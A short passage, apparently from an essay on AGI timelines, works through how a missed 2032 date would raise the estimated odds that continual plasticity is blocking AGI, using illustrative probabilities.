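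Time passing without AGI is also evidence for a necessity argument, though weaker than it may seem. If 2032 ends without AGI, the illustrative numbers put the chance of that at 57%, of which 0.28 × 0.75 = 21 points come from cases where continual plasticity was holding AGI up. The chance that continual plasticity is an obstacle therefore rises from 28% to 21/57, or about 37%. The chance of a 30-year delay rises from 2.8% to about 5.4%. A sceptic could fairly ask for that much of an update, but a missed date could also mean that the baseline was too early for reasons unrelated to the brain.
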